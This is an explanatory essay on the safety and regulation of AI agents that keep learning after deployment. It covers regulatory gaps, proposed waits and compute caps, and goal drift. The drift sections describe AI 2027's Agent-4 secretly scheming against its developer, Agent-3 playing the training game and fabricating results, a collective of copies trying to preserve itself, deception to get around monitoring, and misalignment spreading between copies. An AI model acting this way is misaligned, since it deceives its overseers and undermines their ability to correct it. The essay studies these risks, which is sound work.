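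One way to measure the distance is the KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be a good predictor of forgetting. Suppose the tested checkpoint misbehaves in 3 per cent of sessions and the current version in a proportion p of the same kind of sessions. The KL divergence between their behaviour must then be at least

0.03 × log(0.03 / p) + 0.97 × log(0.97 / (1 − p))

If the company limits the divergence to 0.02, p can't rise above about 8 per cent, but with a limit of 0.56 it could reach 50 per cent. In the earlier example of a question with two good answers, even the gentler kind of training had a divergence of 0.56 on that single question. A limit tight enough to guarantee safe behaviour would therefore rule out a lot of useful learning. A looser limit might still work in practice, since we have no particular reason to expect an ordinary update to make misbehaviour as common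 as the limit allows.

*Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety* suggests limiting how far the learning agent can diverge from the tested checkpoint during each task. Once the agent's choices differed too much from what the checkpoint would have done, the checkpoint would take over. This might teach the agent to depart from the checkpoint only where its new knowledge mattered most. But running two models on every task could be too expensive.

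*Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety* favors storing as much of an agent's learning as possible in readable text, as Claude Code does. If something goes wrong, deleting all the notes restores exactly the agent that evaluators tested, provided its weights and tools haven't changed. Text doesn't guarantee safety, because people may not have time to read thousands of notes, and several notes that are harmless individually might have a bad effect together. But testers can at least copy the notes and test the agent with them.

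Text may not hold everything an agent needs to learn. In one method, a second model reads an agent's attempts and scores and writes better instructions for it, so the improvement is in plain language. Biddulph and Carroll, who developed the method, acknowledge that it performs worse than RL that changes the weights, and that one set of instructions may be too small to hold every useful strategy. If the performance gap is large, companies that rely on notes could lose customers to companies that update weights. If it is small, the choice may depend on which method becomes common first, because companies that have built their software around readable notes will have a reason to keep using them.

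## Do safety rules cover a model that has no release date?

Most AI safety rules require a company to do something before it releases a model. A company that uses a model only internally, and changes it a little every day, may never reach that point.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. It counts only external deployment, so it can keep the promise without showing the institute Agent-2 or Agent-3, and the British government is still uninformed in May 2027. OpenBrain had shown Agent-2 to American officials in February because it wants to stay on good terms with the only people who could stop it. Britain and other close allies get limited access to some copies of Agent-3 in August, when the White House wants their goodwill.

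Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini in July, a week before its public release. After one of them trains the model further on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs what look like very effective instructions for designing such a weapon. But Agent-3-mini is a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, which has been doing OpenBrain's research since March. Outsiders can't learn much about how the larger model behaves at work from a week with the smaller one.

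### California's law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines deployment much as OpenBrain does. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. The law covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

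Some of these duties don't depend on deployment. Suppose a large company uses a model only internally and updates it every day, and no single update makes much difference:

| Duty | What triggers it | Does it apply to this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the model and its risks | "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" | No, because no third party gets it |
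| Review the risks and safeguards | A decision "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally" | Yes, but perhaps only once |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Discovering the incident (the deadline is usually 15 days) | Yes |

The review is part of a safety framework that the company has to write, publish and follow. The company would presumably do the review when it first lets its researchers use the model widely. It is much less clear whether Tuesday's small update counts as another decision to use the model widely, and a company could reasonably say it doesn't.

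That leaves the three-monthly summary as the main regular check. About 90 versions of the model would appear between summaries. At OpenBrain's pace in June 2027, three months would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress. The summaries are also confidential, and the company doesn't need the state's approval to continue.

The phrase "substantially modified" matters once a company sends frequent updates to customers, as Cursor does. SB 53 lets the company define the phrase but requires its framework to explain how it decides. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities rises by 0.5 per cent a day, and the company considers a 10 per cent rise substantial. The company will never have to publish a new report if it compares each version with the previous day's, but will have to publish one about every 20 days if it compares each version with the last one it reported on. The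 law permits either method, so the company can choose whether a series of small changes counts as a substantial modification.

The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts the original training run and all later fine-tuning and RL, so a model can become a frontier model through small updates alone. One that started at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 10²³ every day would cross the threshold after about 100 days. Agent-2 would already be over it, since even Agent-0 took 10²⁷ operations to train. A model crosses the threshold only once, and reaching ten times that amount triggers nothing further.

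The incident rule has gaps too. The theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so OpenBrain might not have to report the theft of Agent-2. Agent-4's lies to its developers fit the definition better, because it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the reporting deadline runs from the day the company discovers the deception, which might be months after the responsible version has ceased to exist.

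From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." The terms it must review don't include "deploy" or "substantially modified."

### Europe's rules and the companies' own

The EU's AI Act mostly applies to general-purpose models that a developer places on the European market. Its preamble exempts models that a company uses purely internally, provided that use isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. Models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the preamble also excludes models used solely for research and development before they reach the market. OpenBrain could argue that Agent-2 is a research tool, though a regulator could reply that it is the kind of powerful model the systemic-risk provision was meant to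 cover.

The code of practice published in July 2025 explains in more detail how developers can comply. Developers who sign it agree to do a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests throughout its life. They choose when to run the lighter tests, for example based on time, training compute or stage of development. They also agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The combined effect of small changes therefore counts, because the model is compared with the last report and not with yesterday's version. But if a model never goes on the market, its developer may never have a report to update.

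In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's life. On that view, updates don't produce a new model, whether they continue for 90 days or 900. The duties also continue throughout the model's life, so this isn't necessarily a loophole, though it would be one under any rule that applied only to new models.

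Some of the companies' early safety frameworks dealt with gradual change more directly. Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, set a goal of retesting models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. Neither schedule depended on a release, so both could apply to an internal model. But Agent-2's three months of daily updates could all fall between two of Anthropic's six-monthly assessments.

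OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly covered agents used only inside the company if they represented a substantial increase in capability. As with SB 53, whether an agent is covered depends on which earlier version the company compares it with. All these frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and the companies have revised them repeatedly.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would directly regulate internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each AI builds its successor without people understanding what is happening.

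Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which suggests that it can decide on internal use separately from public release.

Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much difference a wait would make. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the median results were:

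| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The uncertainty is large, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If each day's version is only slightly better than the last, a company could say that none of them meets that threshold, and the wait would never begin.

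Under endless training, "new model" could mean three things. If it means a new pretraining run, the rule would hardly affect OpenBrain, which probably starts no large runs in 2027. Anthropic's other main measure, a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run, has a similar weakness. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for post-training. Amodei says the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and the company reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues.

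If "new model" means a model with a new name, OpenBrain would wait when it introduced Agent-3 and again when it introduced Agent-4. But the company chooses the names, so it could avoid both waits by calling its model Agent-2 all year.

If it means every update, the rule is much stricter, because OpenBrain's researchers would always be two weeks behind the newest version. At the company's pace in September 2027, two weeks is almost two years of ordinary progress.

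The LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions of a "deployment lag", one based on age and the other on capability. Under the first, a company would use only models that are at least a certain number of months old. Under the second, it would use only AIs no more capable than the ones it had that many months ago, so no one would have to decide when a model becomes new. The second version does require a reliable measure of capability, as does a "freeze", which bars a company from using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research.

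A harder problem is that Agent-2 improves future models even when nobody assigns it research, because every day it generates the data that trains the next version. If each version is a new model, a strict wait would forbid this for two weeks, so OpenBrain would have to train on attempts from an old version, which makes RL less effective. If all the versions are one model, Agent-2 is only improving itself, and the rule doesn't cover its training loop.

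A practical rule would probably allow a model to practise but not to do research. But that distinction would be hard to apply to Agent-4, whose practice tasks include some real AI research. OpenBrain could move more and more of its research into those tasks, where the wait wouldn't apply.

### Counting time, compute or change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that there is no natural point, such as a million or ten million interactions with users, at which a model becomes a new version. Regulators could set an artificial one by requiring new tests once enough time had passed since the last full assessment, once the company had used enough compute on further training, or once the model had changed enough.

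Time is the easiest trigger to check. A company can't dispute whether three months have passed, and the trigger works equally well for changes to weights, notes and tools. But three months might bring almost no change one year and an enormous change the next. A company could also schedule a big update for the day after an assessment. Regulators could shorten the interval as research sped up. To test a model after every three months' worth of ordinary progress, they would have to test it about every nine days at OpenBrain's pace in June, and about every two days at its pace in September.

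A model's compute total includes every small update, and companies already need records of compute to run their data centres. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. They would then limit the share that goes to research on new capabilities, which falls from 64 to 19 per cent in their example. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year.

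A cap of this kind applies to the whole company, so it doesn't matter where one model ends and the next begins. A fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a log that lists each computing job's purpose, model, data and chip-hours. An auditor could use it to check a deployment lag, or to require new tests after a certain number of chip-hours of training. For a model like Agent-2, each entry would have to identify the exact checkpoint, because the name alone could refer to any of 90 versions.

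People would disagree about what to count. If OpenBrain's five training data centres are the same size, counting only the two that update the weights would make a compute trigger take two and a half times as long to take effect as counting all five. Auditors would also have to separate capabilities research from other work, even when companies want to cheat. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak for this, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

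The more fundamental objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Better algorithms produce more progress from the same amount of compute. A small update can also damage a model's safety training, and an agent that changes only its notes uses no training compute.

A trigger based on measured change comes closest to what regulators care about, and the maximum distance suggested by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would be one example. The Initiative also wants companies to log what a model learns after deployment, which would help investigators tell whether the original training or a later update caused an accident. Under its most ambitious proposal, regulators would see the model's behaviour in real time instead of certifying it once.

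Somebody has to choose what to measure, and a company that tracks refusals and hacking skills might miss a growing tendency to flatter its managers. Testing also takes effort, and Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible after every update when each user's agent learns separately.

Regulators could combine the three and require a full assessment when any one reached its limit, counting from the last version that passed. But at the pace of *AI 2027*'s autumn, the next assessment would be due long before the previous one had finished. OpenBrain would have to slow down or use a model that nobody had fully tested. Someone who wants to limit the pace of AI development might consider that an advantage, but the company would probably press for higher limits.

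Another approach is to put evaluators inside the company permanently. Amodei wants a law that gives them roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Such evaluators don't need a release date or a definition of "new model", because they can examine whichever version is running that day. An evaluator inside OpenBrain could have learned about Agent-2 in January, months before Agent-3-mini reached anyone outside the company.

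Evaluators with access to a model still can't stop its training or deployment, and the company may restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. Amodei therefore also wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment when the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. If a model changes every day, officials would also have to decide whether to block one version, all further training, or use of every version since the last one they trusted.

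## Can an agent's goals drift through many small updates?

A change in what an agent is trying to achieve may be the hardest kind of change for an evaluator or regulator to detect. Goal drift is a gradual change, over many updates, in what an agent tends to pursue. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on goal drift. OpenBrain starts 2027 with a mostly well-behaved assistant and by September has an AI that secretly works against the company.

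### How the scenario's agents change

OpenBrain has a document called the Spec, which sets out the goals, rules and principles its models should follow. A model is aligned if it has adopted these as OpenBrain intended. OpenBrain can only train a model and watch how it behaves, because it can't write the Spec into the model directly.

After pretraining, a model can imitate almost any kind of author. Alignment training gets it to consistently imitate one, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant made by OpenBrain. A footnote in *AI 2027* describes a common method, in which engineers give the model a description of such an assistant, collect its replies, and train it on those replies without the description. The model then behaves as if the description were always there, and in the scenario this method works.

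The trouble starts when OpenBrain trains the assistant to succeed at long, difficult tasks. Honesty sometimes costs points, so training favours anything that makes honesty less of an obstacle. *AI 2027* suggests three ways this could happen, and calls the whole account speculation:

- *Redefining a concept.* The agent still tries to be honest, but it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest, or a false claim that it wasn't sure about.
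- *Changing a trade-off.* The agent decides that an assistant who is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest may lie if the task requires it.
- *Turning a means into an end.* At first the agent gathers information and resources, and flatters people, in order to be a better assistant. Working through that reasoning every time takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The agent then pursues these things for their own sake.

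An agent's goals could drift through many small updates without anyone rewarding a bad goal. For example, an agent that reports on experiments might describe a weak result as "promising" and get a slightly better score. A few hundred updates later, it might leave out the failed runs.

*AI 2027* rates Agent-2 as mostly aligned, with a tendency to flatter people and repeat the company's line. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain instead of what is good. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and schemes to achieve them. By the strict standard in one footnote, a model that obeys the Spec only because this helps it achieve some other goal has adopted the Spec in the wrong way, however well it behaves. This may explain why the scenario elsewhere describes all of Agent-4's predecessors, even Agent-2, as misaligned.

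By September, Agent-4's strongest drives are to write code that works, find problems quickly and use computing power well. Training has also steadily reinforced curiosity and a drive to gain power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a research task, that might just mean getting more GPUs. The scenario compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profits and treats regulations as an annoyance. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens all the time in their work, but the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself and grow, much as a company does.

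The collective also accumulates about a decade's worth of history in two months, which gives new ideas time to spread and change. Agent-4 partly grades itself, though according to a footnote, a more careful arrangement might have worked.

All of this happens during the training of Agent-3 and Agent-4. Agent-2, the agent that never finishes learning, gets new weights every day for about three months, and the scenario mentions no change in its goals. So *AI 2027* blames what the training rewards rather than the fact that training never ends, though endless training gives those rewards more time to shape an agent's goals.

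### A model that only plays along

Another passage in *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that an agent's goals would drift endlessly. It says that Agent-3 is arguably already "playing the training game", meaning it has learned to make its behaviour look as desirable as possible while knowingly ignoring what OpenBrain wants whenever complying would reduce its reward. Further training might then hardly change its real goals. The scenario compares Agent-3 to a teenager who has learned to smile and nod when their parents lecture them about politics, so more lectures have little effect on what the teenager thinks.

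In RL, a model that behaves exactly as the graders want scores the same whether it is sincere or has some hidden motive, so training doesn't push an insincere model to become sincere. Such a model could keep much the same goals through thousands of updates. In the AI 2027 scenario, however, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and its goals keep changing.

The two passages may both be right. The scenario's claim is qualified with "arguably", and its Agent-3 mostly keeps its head down and doesn't think much about its long-term goals, so it may have little to protect. Agent-4 also has to learn much harder tasks. A stronger drive to gain knowledge might improve its score on those tasks, and training would then strengthen the drive even in a model that was playing along. A goal that has no effect on the score could also change at random, because training would not correct it.

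If playing along does protect a model's goals, it protects bad ones as well as good ones. An agent that learned to play along while its goals were still close to the Spec might keep them close permanently, but one that learned a month later, with worse goals, might be just as hard to correct. The number of updates would then matter less than the goals the agent had when it learned to play along.

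### Random steps and steady ones

The size of each update says little about how far an agent will eventually move. Picture the agent's tendencies as a point on a map, with the tested checkpoint at the centre, and let every update move the point a distance s. If each step goes in a random direction, many of them partly cancel out, and the typical distance from the centre after n updates is

√n × s

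Suppose each update moves an agent's goals a distance s in a random direction. After 100 updates, the goals are typically about 10 × s from where they started. If every update moves them in the same direction, the distance after n updates is n × s, which is 100 × s after 100 updates.

Real updates probably combine the two. In the following example, each update is almost entirely random but includes a steady push of 0.05s in one direction:

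| Number of updates | Typical distance from random steps | Distance from the steady push |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10s | 5s |
| 400 | 20s | 20s |
| 1,600 | 40s | 80s |

At first the push is hard to distinguish from noise, but later it accounts for most of the change. Agent-2 would receive about 90 updates, one a day, and these would end well before that point. An agent updated every five hours, as at Cursor, would reach 400 updates in about 83 days.

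Lam and colleagues studied random drift. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), they modelled an agent's behaviour as a diffusion process, like ink spreading in water. The more varied the agent's experiences, the faster its behaviour moved away from its starting point. In their simulations, it had changed considerably after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats this figure as a rough order of magnitude because real work may be much more or less varied than the simulation.

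Random drift is still a problem, but it is unlikely to produce anything as specific as a habit of hiding mistakes. It would more likely make an agent erratic, and its users would probably notice. Steady pressure in one direction can change an agent's goals while its work stays as good or improves. The important question is therefore what could apply such pressure for months.

### Learning from whatever the job rewards

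*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post in the LessWrong series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways an agent's goals might change after deployment. One is training on work that nobody selected as training data.

Before release, a developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. An agent that keeps learning after release trains on whatever people ask it to do. The post compares this to an extra stage of post-training whose only objective is to do well at the job. Work changes people in similar ways. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, a salesperson may get better at manipulating others, and a writer whose pay depends on clicks may care less about whether an article is true.

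The post cites the *OpenClaw-RL* experiment as an early example. In it, a simulated student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written. The researchers wanted to test learning from feedback, but the feedback rewarded helping a student deceive a teacher. Composer's drift towards unnecessary questions shows that a reward can also push an agent steadily in the wrong direction in a real product, although asking too many questions poses little danger.

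Longer tasks might add a different kind of pressure. An agent rewarded only after weeks of work has to plan for a distant result and overcome obstacles along the way, which the post suggests could encourage it to think mainly in terms of outcomes.

OpenBrain is less exposed to this kind of drift than a company like Cursor, because it chooses most of Agent-2's exercises. But if its graders consistently score impressive reports above accurate ones, even carefully chosen exercises will push Agent-2 away from accuracy just as steadily.

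### Thinking about its own goals

Reflection could also change an agent's goals. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematization* for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. A person might start out believing that they should keep promises and help friends, and end up a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this kind of thinking can lead someone to care about animals, but also to conclude that mass murder would be justified if it ended all suffering.

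An agent might have several reasons to think about its goals:

- *They conflict.* An honest answer may not be a helpful one, and the agent has to decide which matters more.
- *Its developer wants it to.* Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
- *Nobody has told it what to do.* In an unfamiliar situation, the agent may have to work out what people would want.
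- *Its picture of the world changes.* The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He argued from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people. An AI that valued conscious beings and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would face a similar question.

One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth achieving. The post replies that any good planner has to ask this about the smaller goals along the way, so the agent will have the habit. It is less clear whether an agent would also question its highest goals, and the post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with it.

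Models can already reflect, but a model without lasting memory loses its conclusions when the session ends. A continual learner can save its conclusions, and other copies may read them. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that new beliefs alone may change how an agent behaves. For example, an agent that wants to help its managers might note, after several bad experiences, that they ignore any warning longer than one line. It would then leave information out of its warnings, even though its goals had not changed.

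I find reflection the hardest of these routes to assess, because it could improve an agent's values as easily as corrupt them. It would produce steady drift only if the agent kept reaching similar conclusions. Thousands of copies of one model are more likely to do this than thousands of people are.

### Spread from copy to copy

Goals could also spread between copies. At present, one copy of a chatbot mostly influences others through people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites reports of "spiral personas", characters that emerge in some long chats and persuade users to bring them back in new chats, share the prompts that produce them, and post descriptions of them online. If copies shared a memory bank or learned from one another's work, they could influence each other without going through people.

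Some goals would spread better than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass this goal on to future copies, since they could then help it, while an agent that only wants to finish today's spreadsheet does not. Goals of the first kind might therefore become more common, even if they were very rare at first. For instance, if one copy in 10,000 had such a goal, and the odds that any given copy had it rose by 20 per cent a day, half the copies would have it after about 50 days. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured such a rate.

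An agent whose lessons are all in ordinary text files could copy the files and start another agent with them, without having to steal any weights. The post still presents shared memories that people can't read as a greater concern, because a harmful idea could spread through those unnoticed.

The three routes can also reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general goal when it reflects, and save that goal in a memory that every other copy uses. Agent-2's copies share changes every day because they all get the same new weights. But one copy's odd idea affects the next version only if that copy's attempts pass the filter into the training data, where they are mixed with a huge number of others.

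### Redwood Research's argument

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that such spread is the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developer in the near future. It urges companies to include the possibility in their risk reports.

The argument compares two ways a company could end up with hostile AI. In the first, a model is hostile by the end of training and has to hide it through nearly every test, which takes a lot of skill. In the second, the model has mostly good intentions and doesn't need to hide anything during the tests. It adopts a dangerous goal only in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious real task, and the goal then spreads to other copies. If one session in 10,000 triggered the problem, a test of 4,100 sessions would miss it about two times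 in three.

The goal could spread in several ways that don't require any change to the weights. Copies might leave traces of it in code that other copies read, or in posts on the internet. A copy that broke into the company's systems might alter other copies' instructions or memory files. Redwood Research gives a real example: xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period, after a trait that had begun by accident spread during deployment. Redwood mentions continual weight updates and shared memories stored as vectors only as possible future routes.

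Redwood also considers this outcome quite unlikely with current models, because they are unreliable and not very good at stealth or long-term planning. "Most plausible" therefore means only more plausible than the other routes. The Grok case is only weak evidence for the dangerous version, since everyone could see what was happening, while a goal of gaining influence over years would have to spread unnoticed.

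Of the company reports Redwood examined, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this risk explicitly. Anthropic argued that the model wasn't good enough at secret long-term planning to avoid detection. Redwood largely agrees but expects this argument to stop working soon. A company could also point out that nothing like this had happened with its earlier models, but that is less reassuring when each new model is more capable than the last. Redwood wants companies to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its deployment instead of assuming they do.

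### Can a narrow lesson have broad effects?

Some experiments suggest that a small amount of bad training can change much more than the behaviour it targets. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known one, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, and the models became misaligned in general. Later work found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in several model families and sizes. If it also happens in daily retraining, a job that rewards one bad habit might be enough to make an agent dishonest in general.

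The effect may be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also made models misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, but found that the result depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make a model misaligned, realign it, and repeat the cycle. They also found little evidence that the misalignment corresponds to a stable change inside the models.

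These experiments differ considerably from daily retraining. The researchers deliberately trained on one narrow kind of data, while a company like OpenBrain would mix thousands of kinds of exercises and filter out poor work, so examples of any single narrow habit would make up a tiny part of each day's batch. But a company that retrained daily could repeat the same mistake for months.

Experiments on agents that train on their own output are closer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) summarises work by Shao and colleagues on what they call misevolution. In their experiments, self-training made agents less likely to refuse unsafe requests, and agents that stored their experiences sometimes stored unsafe patterns that overrode their original limits. Changes to tools and workflows also caused problems. *SEABench* uses the term *endogenous misalignment* for cases like these, in which the harm comes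 from ordinary tasks and feedback rather than an attack. For example, an agent might skip a check, learn that the customer was happy, and then skip the check for everyone. A fall in refusals is a loss of caution that the company can measure, which is still a long way from Agent-4's secret plans.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Agent-2's training data comes from the previous day's version, so it matters whether a model can pass on its tendencies through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen and named it *subliminal learning*.

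Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with several variations. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved wolves, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything else and kept 10,000. They then fine-tuned a student, the same model without the instruction about wolves, on these numbers. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves.

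The student learned through LoRA, the method that trains a small set of add-on weights. The add-on's rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. The results depended on the rank, and on whether the student saw the same system prompt (the standing text that opens a conversation) as during its training:

| Rank of the add-on | Mentions of wolves, same system prompt | Mentions of wolves, no system prompt |
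|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

At the best LoRA rank, about half the answers mentioned wolves, although the training data contained only numbers. But most of the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt, and all of it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on. The effect didn't appear at all for dolphins, or with Meta's Llama 3.1. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA.

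*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a possible explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. Removing this shift weakened the student's preference, and adding it to an untrained model produced the preference. The researchers, too, found subliminal learning only with low-rank methods like LoRA.

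Other work suggests the effect is more general. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it on seven new tasks. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original result with a model of 7 billion weights, but finds that the effect varies between traits, tasks and models. Cloud and colleagues had also found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, so outsiders can't check whether it uses something like LoRA. If full fine-tuning prevents the effect, OpenBrain has less to worry about, since it would probably train all the weights, as Cursor does.

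### Does this apply to Agent-2?

Agent-2 fits the experiments in one respect, because its successive versions share nearly everything. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that a trait doesn't pass between a teacher and a student that started from different base models. The review also warns that filtering out examples by their meaning isn't enough to stop a harmful trait. OpenBrain's filters could therefore remove every dishonest answer and still leave traces of a dishonest tendency in the remaining answers.

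But the experiments cover a single round, whereas Agent-2 goes through dozens. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) comes closer by passing a trait down a line of models, and describes the result as slow decay. If each model passed on 90 per cent of a trait's strength to the next, about 35 per cent would remain after 10 rounds and almost nothing after 90. Most studies also give the teacher its trait by instructing it or shifting its internal activity. At least one found that students picked up less of a trait when the teacher had acquired it through fine-tuning, as Agent-2 would have.

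A more basic difference is that the student in these experiments starts without the trait and can get it only from the data. Each version of Agent-2 starts with the previous version's weights, so it already has that version's tendencies. Subliminal learning would mostly reinforce those tendencies and wouldn't, by itself, push Agent-2's goals in a new direction.

However, it could make a bad tendency harder to remove. If OpenBrain corrected the weights on Tuesday but kept training on Monday's data, the old tendency might partly return. The simplest remedy would be to throw out data from before the correction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another, a penalty for moving away from the starting model during fine-tuning. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the penalty greatly reduced the unwanted trait and kept much of the improvement on the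 task. A trait could also grow and then fade during training, so a test of the final checkpoint might miss it.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* suggests a way to find a hidden trait in the updates themselves. If the same teacher model writes training data for many different tasks, each task changes the student's weights differently, but the trait shifts them in the same direction. The researchers compare the updates and isolate what they have in common. OpenBrain could compare updates from its vast range of exercises, but those updates would share a lot besides hidden traits, such as general improvements in reasoning.

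### Correction as part of the loop

Each update could make an agent worse, but it also gives the company a chance to improve it. If a frozen model misleads users in an unexpected situation, the company usually has to patch its instructions or wait for the next release. With daily retraining, the company could train the model on that situation the same night.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes doing this routinely. Under the post's proposal, a loop like Composer's would include a small amount of character training every day, which strengthens the personality and values the developer wants, before the new version is deployed. Jackson and colleagues describe tests before each release of Composer, but no character training.

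The AI company Reflection already does something similar within ordinary RL. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model Beam to keep its identity as a helpful assistant. During RL, Beam faces ordinary questions about who it is and attempts to talk it into being something else, and a judging model scores its answers. Reflection does this because earlier research found that models that depart from their assistant character are more likely to misbehave. But the report describes a step in producing one model, so it doesn't establish that the identity would survive months of further training.

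Regular correction could greatly reduce drift. Suppose each day's training moves an agent a distance s, and a round of character training then removes a tenth of its total distance from the tested checkpoint. If the daily steps were in random directions, the agent would stay only about 2s from the checkpoint, however long the process went on. If they were all in the same direction, it would get no further than 9s away, because at that distance each day's correction cancels the day's step. Without correction, the same steps would take it 100s away after 100 days. As with bounded updates, this works only if the reference point is fixed.

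But that point can't stay the same forever. *Beyond Static Models* observes that the target of alignment moves, because laws and norms change and people disagree about what good behaviour is. A company would sometimes need to move the point deliberately, and would have to distinguish its own changes from the agent's drift.

Daily correction also keeps later work from overriding the original alignment training. If that training happens once and the agent then works for years, work eventually makes up nearly all of its experience. A small daily share of character training prevents this, though a strong reward for something else may still outweigh it.

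*AI 2027* provides the strongest argument against relying on correction, because OpenBrain already corrects its agents in the scenario. Agent-4 gets alignment training along with its new skills, but its graders can't reliably recognise dishonesty. Agent-3 fabricates results less often as its honesty training continues, but OpenBrain can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Correction can remove only the faults that somebody can detect, so more frequent rounds don't solve the problem, and they might teach an agent to hide its mistakes more quickly.

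*An Emergent Mirage* repeatedly restored good behaviour in a misaligned model, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to correct an agent every day. But the good behaviour was just as easy to undo, so a correction might not last until the next one.

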